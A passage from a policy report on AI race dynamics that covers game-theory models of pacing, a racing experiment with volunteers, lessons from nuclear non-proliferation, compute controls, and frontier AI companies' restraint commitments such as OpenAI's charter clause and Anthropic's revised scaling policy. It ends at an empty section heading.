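In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. If safety research moves at half of full speed, with α = 2 and β = 1, this range covers disaster rates between 0.5 and 1, so either outcome is possible at a rate of 0.9.

The same numbers support an argument against forgoing. With the disaster rate still at 0.9 whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, and with the paper's discount rate of 3, each firm in a tied pair has future profits worth 0.40 if both pace forever and 0.34 if both race. Each will pace as long as it expects breaking away to start a race.

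When the second firm stays out for good, the remaining firm's profits are worth 0.50 if it paces and 0.53 if it races, so it races. Pacing had been more profitable because the rival could respond. A developer near the frontier that drops out could therefore make the leader less careful, at least when the danger falls in this middle range. A smaller actor far behind gives up much less influence by staying out, because it could not respond soon enough to matter if the leader raced. The leaders can also still restrain one another.

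This restraint depends on firms seeing what their rivals are doing. In a version where firms hide new models until they release them, a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Gan's model gives a different estimate of what one developer's restraint achieves. When one of three equal developers cuts its research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three followed the same rule as the first, the chance would fall to 6%, so one developer acting alone achieves about 27% of that reduction.

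Even so, 18 percentage points would be a large benefit. It comes from removing a third of the assumed danger and from rivals partly following the example. Neither is likely when a smaller actor decides not to build frontier AI, because it accounts for much less than a third of the danger and the leaders are not racing against it. Rivals may not follow an equal developer's example either. In Gan's model, small acts of restraint make rivals speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what each developer would be worth anyway.

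Gan also considers a case in which all developers publish their discoveries immediately. No developer can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace a common rule would have set. Today's open-weight releases fall well short of this, because developers publish late and keep much of their research private. A smaller actor that publishes its own work would not change the leaders' incentives unless the leaders published theirs too.

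### An experiment with paid volunteers

All these models assume that actors calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited volunteers online, paired them up and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their main statistical analysis covers 338 participants.

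In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in every round: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further received 100 points, worth £2. If the players were level, they split the prize.

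Unsafe choices carried a risk of losing everything earned in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han ran versions with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. In the 60% version, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 60% chance of losing everything, and one who had chosen it half the time had a 30% chance.

In the 90% version, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. Participants still chose Unsafe 56% of the time from the second round onwards.

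Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe equally often at 60% and 90%. They chose it more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%, a version the researchers added after seeing that people's behavior differed from the original model's predictions.

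The finding in the paper's title came from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was imitation, since players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Depending on the statistical model, this roughly doubled the odds. The effect of being ahead or behind was much less stable:

| Statistical model | Change in log-odds of choosing Unsafe per step ahead | Statistically significant at 5%? |
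|---|---|---|
| Previous choices and position | +0.11 | No |
| The same, with first-round choice | +0.07 | No |
| Previous choices and position, with interactions | −0.24 | No |
| The same, with first-round choice | −0.30 | Yes, narrowly (p = 0.048) |

A negative number means that players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often and those behind chose it more often. The number is negative and statistically significant in only one of the four models, and it is positive in two. In the two models with interactions, the number applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. In the last model, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play when the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

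The rules might lead players who were behind to take some extra risks even if nobody feared losing. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe without danger and earn more in each round. In a real AI race, an accident in its own laboratory could harm a country that fell behind, even if it went on to lose.

The risk was also private, in that a player's recklessness could ruin that player but never the rival. The experiment therefore did not test how people behave when they might harm others as well as themselves, a limit Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. People might take more care if an accident would hurt everyone, or less if most of the harm would fall on others.

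Participants also could not leave the race without forfeiting their earnings. They could only choose how recklessly to compete, which is the choice facing a leader or a laggard committed to racing. The experiment would come much closer to a smaller actor's decision if a setback hit both players and either could take a fixed sum to drop out.

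## What made nuclear restraint last, and whether AI meets those conditions

Many countries with the industry and scientists to build nuclear weapons, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada, have not built them. Researchers have studied why, using statistics on most countries since 1945 and government records from individual cases. Their findings are relevant to frontier AI because a country's promise not to build it may not last if nothing holds the country to it.

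### Three motives for building a bomb

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) set out three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb to meet a foreign threat. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians push for it because it helps their budgets or careers. In the norms model, having or refusing the bomb shows what kind of country a state wants to be. De Gaulle's argument to Kennedy was about security, but Sagan thought French leaders also wanted the bomb as a mark of great-power rank.

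Each model implies a different remedy. An ally's protection addresses a security threat, but not a laboratory's desire for a bigger budget. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* (Farago, 2025) compares several cases and concludes that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms. Farago warns the United States not to count on democracy or international norms to restrain allies that face growing nuclear threats.

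A state also needs the opportunity to build. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) rated each potential nuclear state on the threat it faced, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection it had from allies. They argue that a weak, unprotected state may badly want the bomb, but its enemies can attack before the bomb is finished. A strong ally shields the programme from attack but may also remove the reason for it. The states most likely to build are therefore those that face a threat and are either strong themselves or only partly protected by an ally.

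### What the statistics can show

Sonali Singh and Christopher Way tested several explanations together in "The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation" (2004), with data on about 150 countries from 1945 to 2000. They treated exploring nuclear weapons, running a serious programme and acquiring a weapon as separate steps, and estimated the yearly chance that a state would take each one. Rivalries and frequent military disputes made a nuclear programme more likely, while an alliance with a great power and close ties to the world economy made it less likely. Rising wealth increased the chance in poor countries, which could then afford a programme, but reduced it in rich ones.

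The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to measure, because governments choose whether to join. A country that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by signing. Another may want one but sign under pressure from its allies, and a third may sign under one government and regret it under the next. All three look the same in the data, and those that wanted the weapon have no reason to admit it.

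This can be misleading. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want a bomb, and 10 of them will start a programme whatever the treaty requires.

| | Joined the treaty | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Want a bomb | 4 | 16 |
| Do not want one | 76 | 4 |
| Start a programme | 2 (2.5%) | 8 (40%) |

Members are sixteen times less likely to start a programme, even though the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the American think tank CSIS, explains their method. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year based on its other characteristics, then paired members with similar non-members and compared them. The estimated yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

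This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrained its members. Desire for the bomb could still explain some of the difference, because governments conceal it and the model cannot measure it directly. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such unmeasured factors would need quite large effects to reverse the result. But of the 13 other studies they reviewed, only six linked membership with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

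Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, questioned the whole statistical literature by testing 31 variables that earlier studies had considered important. Most did not explain past proliferation well, and even fewer helped to predict it. Bell checked whether each variable kept its effect when he changed the others in the model, whether a model built on some cases could predict others, and whether an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data into groups would find patterns that simpler methods miss.

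Prediction is difficult partly because nuclear programmes are rare. If one country in a hundred started a programme each year, a forecaster who always said "no" would be right 99% of the time. Bell's result therefore doesn't show that alliances or threats are unimportant. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, agree with most of his criticisms but add that crude measurements can hide a real cause. They want researchers to study individual cases more closely.

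### Protection with a threat attached

Restraint held in West Germany even though it faced Soviet forces across its border and had the industry to build a bomb. In 1954 it promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, but did not rule out making them elsewhere. It discussed joint production with France and Italy until de Gaulle ended the project in 1958, and then sought a share in NATO's nuclear forces.

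Gene Gerzhoy's "Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint" (2015) uses government records to explain why West Germany did not build nuclear weapons. West German leaders doubted the American guarantee, much as de Gaulle did. Washington overcame their resistance by making the guarantee conditional, so that West Germany might lose American protection if it built a bomb. West Germany could not defend itself without that protection, and it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

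South Korea was a similar case. After the United States withdrew an army division in 1971, President Park Chung-hee's government began a secret nuclear weapons programme. It backed down in the mid-1970s, when the United States threatened both the alliance and South Korea's supply of civilian nuclear technology. Both countries depended on the United States, which made its guarantee valuable and the threat to withdraw it effective. But such a threat works only if the ally also believes that complying will keep it safe.

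### Sanctions, trade and civilian reactors

Sanctions have worked mainly by deterring countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, according to Nicholas Miller's "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014). In the late 1970s, American laws made sanctions against new programmes much more credible. Miller's statistics and case studies suggest that countries dependent on American trade or protection then mostly avoided starting one. The countries that went ahead had little to lose, which is why sanctions have rarely stopped a programme that was already running.

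Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007), which compares nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East, puts more weight on how rulers stay in power. Solingen argues that leaders whose power relies on exports and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons because they would frighten investors and trading partners, while leaders who rely on protected industries and nationalism have less reason to avoid them. Solingen and Malnight say that decisions to give up nuclear weapons since the 1970s have been strongly associated with decisions to embrace the global economy.

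They also use Park to show why statistics miss this. He adopted an export strategy in 1964, when South Korea traded very little, so a measure based on trade volumes would have put him in the wrong group. But that strategy did not stop him from starting a nuclear weapons programme several years later, though it may have made him easier to dissuade.

Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes one expert's claim that nuclear energy programmes are "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route" to the bomb. Reactors produce plutonium, so a treaty that promises civilian nuclear technology could undermine itself. But Miller argues that a civilian programme also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to notice, and gives the country imported fuel and equipment to lose.

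### How restraint broke in North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 under Soviet pressure but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors.

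In 2002, when the reactors were years behind schedule, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Throughout the freeze, North Korea had kept about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several weapons.

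NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that can make an arms control agreement viable: detecting a serious violation, detecting it in time, and responding to it. Inspectors detected North Korea's violation, but the response failed because the country had little American trade to lose and an attack might have started a war that devastated Seoul. North Korea also had more reason to want a bomb because the collapse of the Soviet Union had left it without a dependable protector.

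North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But a country can prepare to build weapons while in the treaty and finish after it leaves.

### Nuclear restraint in 2026

The treaty's members meet every five years to review it. The meeting that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that one important obstacle was a sentence saying that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted that the document criticize Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the final draft had dropped an earlier condemnation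 of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, had already expired. The United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The failure to reach consensus changed no legal obligations, and the treaty still has 191 members. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describes support for the treaty as strong in words but weak in action.

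The attacks on Iran are a harder test of nuclear restraint. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it again on 28 February 2026. On 9 November, Iran's foreign ministry said the country remained committed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb* says inspectors could reach only the power plant at Bushehr. IAEA head Rafael Grossi had told the Security Council in October that the agency could not verify Iran's nuclear material.

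Some Iranian politicians want to leave the NPT. Lawmakers have registered ten proposals for withdrawal, which requires three months' notice, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. One member of parliament argued that Iran should build a bomb first and then withdraw. Iran's state-run Press TV reported in *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had joined the calls to reconsider membership.

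Other governments can draw opposite lessons from the war. In an interview for The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, Grossi pointed to the deaths of Middle Eastern leaders who had sought nuclear weapons, and urged rulers who wanted them to negotiate. A European diplomat replied that the rulers of Iran, Iraq and Libya had all negotiated and were dead, while North Korea's Kim Jong Un was alive. Grossi also confirmed that American allies, including Germany and South Korea, were privately discussing nuclear weapons because they no longer trusted American protection. Washington once restrained both countries by threatening to withdraw that protection.

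The attacks have also made inspection harder. Iran's government says it cannot cooperate normally while its facilities remain vulnerable to bombing. A government may have other reasons to hide its sites, but it will be less willing to show them to inspectors if it expects an attack to follow. The same problem could arise with AI, because a register of data centres would also help anyone planning to sabotage them.

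### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

The nuclear record suggests six conditions that help a country's restraint last: a protector it trusts, inputs that others can control, inspections that find cheating in time for others to respond, penalties it fears before it starts a weapons program, civilian benefits, and enough latency (the ability to build a weapon quickly) to let it change its mind. Few countries had all six. Sweden, for example, had latency but no formal security guarantee.

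Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) consider a similar arrangement for AI, which they call "NPT+", in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. A small club of states would develop the most powerful systems, agree on norms for using them, and compensate everyone else, perhaps with access to the systems over the internet. They think this is the most feasible kind of multilateral control because the leaders would be more willing to join if they kept their position, and could start with export controls before anyone else agreed. Cheating would also matter less than under a treaty that bound the great powers, since a tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power far less than the first one did.

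Researchers found no clear case of major powers agreeing to limit the development of a powerful weapon that had no substitute. Smaller states have accepted such limits because a great power could protect them better than their own weapons would. A guarantee of protection is therefore important for AI too, but it is less clear what the great power would promise.

| Danger to a smaller actor | What a leader could promise | Why the promise might fail |
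|---|---|---|
| A rival attacks with better AI | To defend it, using the leader's best systems | The leader might not risk its own safety |
| The leader cuts off access | To keep supplying it | The government making the promise can also break it |
| The leader dominates everyone | Not to exploit its lead | Nobody could enforce the promise |
| The leader loses control of its AI | To take more care | The leader might fail despite trying |

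Only the danger in the top row closely resembles the Cold War problem. West Germany feared the Soviet Union and had American protection, but a middle power without frontier AI may fear its protector as well. A conventional alliance could cover AI-enabled attacks by third parties. American troops in Europe made the promise to defend allies more believable, and a leading AI power that ran much of its own essential computing in an allied country would have a comparable reason to defend that country. This would not help the ally if the leading power became the threat.

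AI comes closer to meeting the condition on civilian benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask whether outsiders could benefit from the technology without receiving the parts that create the main risks. With hosted models they largely could, since a hospital can use a model without learning how to train one. But the Fable suspension showed how quickly a supplier can withdraw that benefit.

### Are chips like fissile material?

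Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the inputs of AI into algorithms, data and computing power. They consider computing power the best point of control because algorithms and data are easy to copy and steal. Uranium and plutonium have a similar role in controlling nuclear weapons, because a country that knows how to design a bomb still cannot make one without them.

| | Weapons-grade uranium or plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
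|---|---|---|
| Production | A few states with specialised plants | Almost all by one company in Taiwan |
| Ordinary uses | Very few | Many, across the economy |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years |
| Use from another country | Impossible | Possible over the internet |
| After use | The explosion destroys it | The chip can train another model |

MIRI argues that chips are easier to control because they come from few suppliers and have a short working life. Rising training costs also help, because fewer states and companies can afford them.

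AI chips are difficult to control because so many other people need them. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a non-proliferation scheme would be very hard to build if advanced AI used the same chips as the rest of the economy. Two years later, banks, hospitals and factories run AI on the kinds of chips that developers use for training. Inspectors who found a few kilograms of plutonium in a warehouse would know something was wrong, but ten thousand AI chips could belong to an ordinary cloud company. Controls would therefore have to cover how people use the chips, including customers who rent them from another country.

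### Could a country train in secret?

The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of material that is ready for use within about a month. For AI, the equivalent question is how many chips a hidden training run needs, and for how long. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues assumes that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, a year-long run would need:

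| Size of the training run | H100 chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 3,200 | 4–5 megawatts |
| 10²⁸ operations | 320,000 | Nearly half a gigawatt |

A site with 3,200 chips would look like any other small data centre. One with 320,000 would be extremely hard to hide, because it would need a power station's worth of electricity and a very large order of chips. Inspectors could probably detect an attempt to reach the frontier, but not every attempt to build a weaker model. Better algorithms would make their task harder. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 320,000 chips today would need about 36,000 in two years.

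A government could also spread a training run over several sites, or use fewer chips for longer. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest countermeasures such as a register of advanced chips, location trackers and rules that make suppliers identify their customers. They also prefer a simple limit on computing power to one based on whether a use is good or bad, because inspectors would lose time arguing about the difference. Inspectors need to find violations quickly so that the other members can stop the project before it finishes.

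Non-nuclear states have accepted inspections like these for decades, so a middle power might accept them for AI. The leaders probably would not, but NPT+ would not require them to, which is one reason Emery-Xu and colleagues think it could work. However, a club whose members inspect everyone except themselves would revive an old complaint about the nuclear treaty. Argentina called that treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

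### Copied and published models

Unlike a nuclear weapon, a trained AI model is easy to copy, and running it takes far less computing power than training it. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that some technology leaders and diplomats fear this will make the spread of AI almost impossible to stop.

If a non-proliferation scheme aims to keep a dangerous ability, such as help with biological weapons, in a few hands, one published model with that ability defeats it, because no inspector could recover every copy. The club of frontier AI builders would have to stop its own members from publishing such models and protect the files from theft, and neither task involves the countries that promised not to build.

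If the only aim is to persuade smaller actors not to train frontier models, publishing such models may help, because it weakens the case for a national programme. Theft of the leaders' best model would be more disruptive, because the thief would reach the frontier immediately, without needing a large data centre that others could detect. But the thief would still need many chips to serve millions of users, and the stolen model would fall behind once the leaders released a better one.

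### Who would punish a country that built?

Miller's work suggests that penalties work best on countries that depend on whoever imposes them. Most middle powers rely on the United States for chips, cloud computing and often defence, so an American threat should deter them more than it did North Korea. A promise not to build would also be fairly easy to enforce at home, because most frontier developers are companies and, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, the law can bind a company in ways it cannot bind a state.

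No treaty currently bans countries from training frontier models, and no US law punishes allies that try. To enforce a ban, governments would first have to agree on what counts as a violation, because a training run produces no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion.

They would also have to punish their partners for violations. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect powerful states to overlook these, as Washington did with Pakistan in the 1980s, when it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Chip companies would press for looser rules too. This pressure grows as the danger seems to lessen. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced their strict controls on technology exports with a weaker arrangement.

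Norms currently do little to discourage countries from building frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that international norms explain much of the nuclear restraint since the 1960s, but frontier AI carries no similar stigma. Governments present national models as a sign of modernity, and domestic companies and research ministries benefit from the programmes. In Sagan's terms, domestic politics and norms both push towards building, even where security gives no strong reason to.

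### Latency when the frontier moves

A latent nuclear state's knowledge of how to build a bomb stays useful. A bomb like the one that destroyed Hiroshima would still destroy a city today, so a country that learned how to build one in 1965 would not have had to start again in 1975. Restraint was easier to accept because the country could keep its reactors and engineers and reconsider if it came to feel unsafe.

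How AI latency works depends on what a country wants to be able to build. Falling costs make any fixed level of capability easier to reach, so a government that wants insurance against losing access to foreign models could keep a small team in practice and build a modest model later.

Staying within reach of frontier AI is much harder than staying within reach of a nuclear weapon. If a country that could build a frontier model today stopped buying chips and training large models, it would lose that ability within a year or two, because the leaders would be using more chips and newer methods. To stay equally close, it would have to keep doing both, which would cost nearly as much as a frontier programme and look much like one. A government that fears domination by whoever has the best AI therefore cannot rely on being able to build its own later, as a nuclear-capable state could.

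The difference would shrink if AI reached a plateau. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this the main test of whether NPT+ would be enough. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, an extra warhead added little, so they could agree on limits without much risk. AI might reach a similar point if developers learned to make one class of systems safe and anything more powerful offered only a small advantage. If more powerful and riskier systems always offered a large advantage, club members would keep taking risks however many outsiders had promised to stay out.

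Partial restraint could even increase the danger in that case. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a country with a serious security problem and too few chips might save computing power by neglecting safety. A plateau would remove much of the pressure to do this. But it would also make a late programme more likely to succeed, so inspectors would have to watch more countries able to build frontier AI.

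## What companies behind the frontier have done

A company that falls behind in frontier AI can license a rival's model, sell itself or switch to another product, options that a state lacks. It also answers to investors, who would lose their money if its programme failed but would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a global catastrophe. It has no territory to defend, so it has less to fear than a government from a rival's decisive strategic advantage. Companies' choices are therefore better evidence on whether a second-rank programme is profitable than on whether a state is safe without one.

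### Companies that stopped or licensed

In March 2024, the Californian start-up Inflection AI announced a model that it said nearly matched GPT-4 with 40% of the computing power. Twelve days later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders, and most of the staff followed. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before, but it had no profitable product. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection turned to business software, and in November its new chief executive said it was no longer trying to build the next generation of models.

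Other companies made similar choices:

| Company | Date | What changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adept (US) | June 2024 | Its founders joined Amazon, which licensed its technology | Training its own large models would have meant constant fundraising |
| Character.AI (US) | August 2024 | Its founders returned to Google, which licensed its models | Many more ready-made models had become available |
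| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | September 2024 | It turned to helping customers use AI | Having a European language model was not enough of a business |
| 01.AI (China) | Early 2025 | It stopped training very large models and built on DeepSeek's | A start-up could not afford them |
| Apple (US) | January 2026 | It chose Google's Gemini as the basis for its next models | Google's technology was the most capable foundation |

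None of these companies said it had changed course because its models might be dangerous. These were commercial decisions, and they support the futility argument more than the argument about shared hazards.

Apple's case is the most telling because Apple had plenty of money. Bloomberg reported before the deal that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year for a licence. Leicht estimates that a new frontier developer would have to spend an average of $125 billion a year, which is more than 100 times that price and more than the $112 billion profit Apple made in its 2025 financial year. Apple still trains smaller models of its own, so it has given up less than a company that closes its laboratory.

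Amazon has retreated only partly. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, citing insiders who spoke to Business Insider, reports that the company stopped developing several of its Nova models, including the flagship, but kept them running for existing customers. It also closed the laboratory it had set up after the Adept deal. Amazon moved the resources to another research group, which was due to present a new model in autumn 2026. Its investments in Anthropic and OpenAI could exceed $100 billion. A shareholder in the leading companies profits from their success without having to match them, but its shares don't protect it if those companies' governments restrict access to their models.

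xAI had enormous computing power but still struggled. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, the team that did the first and largest stage of training shrank to fewer than five people. The company rented computing power to Anthropic and Google, supposedly as a stopgap.

These retreats did little to slow the race, because much of the talent and equipment went to companies still in it. Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, became a technical leader of Gemini. Similarly, when a government decides not to buy chips while they are scarce, the leading AI companies can buy them instead.

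### The commercial case for following

Mustafa Suleyman, who founded Inflection before running Microsoft's consumer AI business, told CNBC in April 2025 that Microsoft aimed to be a close second. He said that waiting three to six months for others to reach the frontier made it cheaper to build a model for a specific purpose.

Suppose being first earns a company an extra $1 billion a month until others catch up, and a company that waits four months can build an equivalent model for $5 billion less. Waiting gives up $4 billion and saves $5 billion, so the company that waits comes out $1 billion ahead. That advantage disappears if the leader uses those four months to win customers who never leave, or to speed up its research so much that the gap widens.

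Microsoft did not choose this strategy entirely freely. Its contract with OpenAI gave it OpenAI's models but limited how far it could pursue the most advanced AI by itself. The two companies renegotiated the contract in October 2025, giving Microsoft more freedom to build, and within weeks Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. Until then, Microsoft had been content to follow while it had secure access to the leader's models and a contract that discouraged competition, much as supporters of conditional restraint would expect.

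Followers also depend on what the leaders allow. xAI trained its coding models on answers from Anthropic's Claude until Anthropic revoked its access, and The Decoder reports that xAI's engineers then continued through personal accounts and an intermediary. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* raises the more serious possibility that leading developers might keep their best models to themselves and sell only the products they build with them. This would be most tempting for a company with a narrow lead, since selling the model helps competitors make rival products. But the leaders would lose much of their income from selling access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea. If the leaders did withhold their best models, companies that license their AI would have to use older or open-weight models.

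### Companies that kept training from behind

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, shows that a company can grow without catching up with the frontier. It publishes the weights of many of its models and sells others that customers can run on their own machines. In September 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in a deal that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Mistral's chief executive told the Financial Times in February 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $400 million, twenty times the figure a year earlier. Its customers include the French armed forces.

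Mistral's revenue is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier programme. It earns that revenue partly because European customers want a supplier outside American control, so it doesn't need the best model. Governments can take Mistral's success as evidence that a market exists for a fallback developer, but not that such a developer can reach the frontier.

DeepSeek, which is financed by a Chinese hedge fund, was behind the frontier when it published its R1 model in January 2025. Investors were alarmed by how cheaply it appeared to have matched American systems, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at about $5.6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments. It gave the model away, so other companies could profit from it too. That made it easier for 01.AI, another company behind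 the frontier, to stop training very large models of its own.

Mistral and DeepSeek both had backers who would accept something other than quick profits. Judging the strategy by these two alone would leave out Inflection and Adept, which lacked such backing or could not get enough of it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to start helping it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with details agreed case by case. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race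 without time for safety.

The clause applies only when OpenAI is behind, and few companies have promised in writing to hold back in that position. But it lets OpenAI judge whether the rival is safe enough and how likely it is to succeed. If the two were level, OpenAI could also say that neither was about to succeed first. The two-year trigger is only an example, so even a forecast that met it would not automatically bind the company.

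OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger, as Reuters and others reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined, and Altman returned within days. The directors did not say they were applying the charter when they made the approach.

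At other times OpenAI has reacted to Anthropic by speeding up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* reports that when OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman immediately ordered staff to rush out a competing product. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring but, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That decision may have delayed the AI boom by some months, but OpenAI still started it by releasing ChatGPT.

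The clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes that OpenAI's newer principles, published in April, put more emphasis on spreading economic benefits. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. That argument is hard to reconcile with helping a single project win. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This commitment concerns how OpenAI builds its own systems and does not require it to give way to anyone.

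Carrying out the 2018 promise could also be legally risky because it would mean an agreement between competitors. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four American consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI down. The consumers rely on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace would need an exemption from antitrust law. The case may fail. A company that pauses alone avoids this legal risk because it needs no agreement.

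### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards its own models would need at each level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company had committed to pause development if it could not meet those requirements. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic would now delay development if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Without such a lead, it no longer promises to pause, though *Time* reported that it promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

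OpenAI's promise would bind it only when it was behind, whereas Anthropic's binds it only when it is well ahead.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development because, it argued, a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. If the others carried on, in the policy's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns.

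Anthropic's argument for carrying on best fits a company near the front, whose models influence what others do. A company two years behind does not set the pace, so its pause would change little. But it would also give up little influence over safety by pausing, so it could not use the argument to justify continuing.

If six developers all adopted this reasoning and each promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, at most one would have to pause at any time. None would have to pause while the race was close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

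A supporter who had pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had given up this freedom. The blogger thezvi, who is more critical, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought the company had broken its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

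### What a company can achieve by pausing alone

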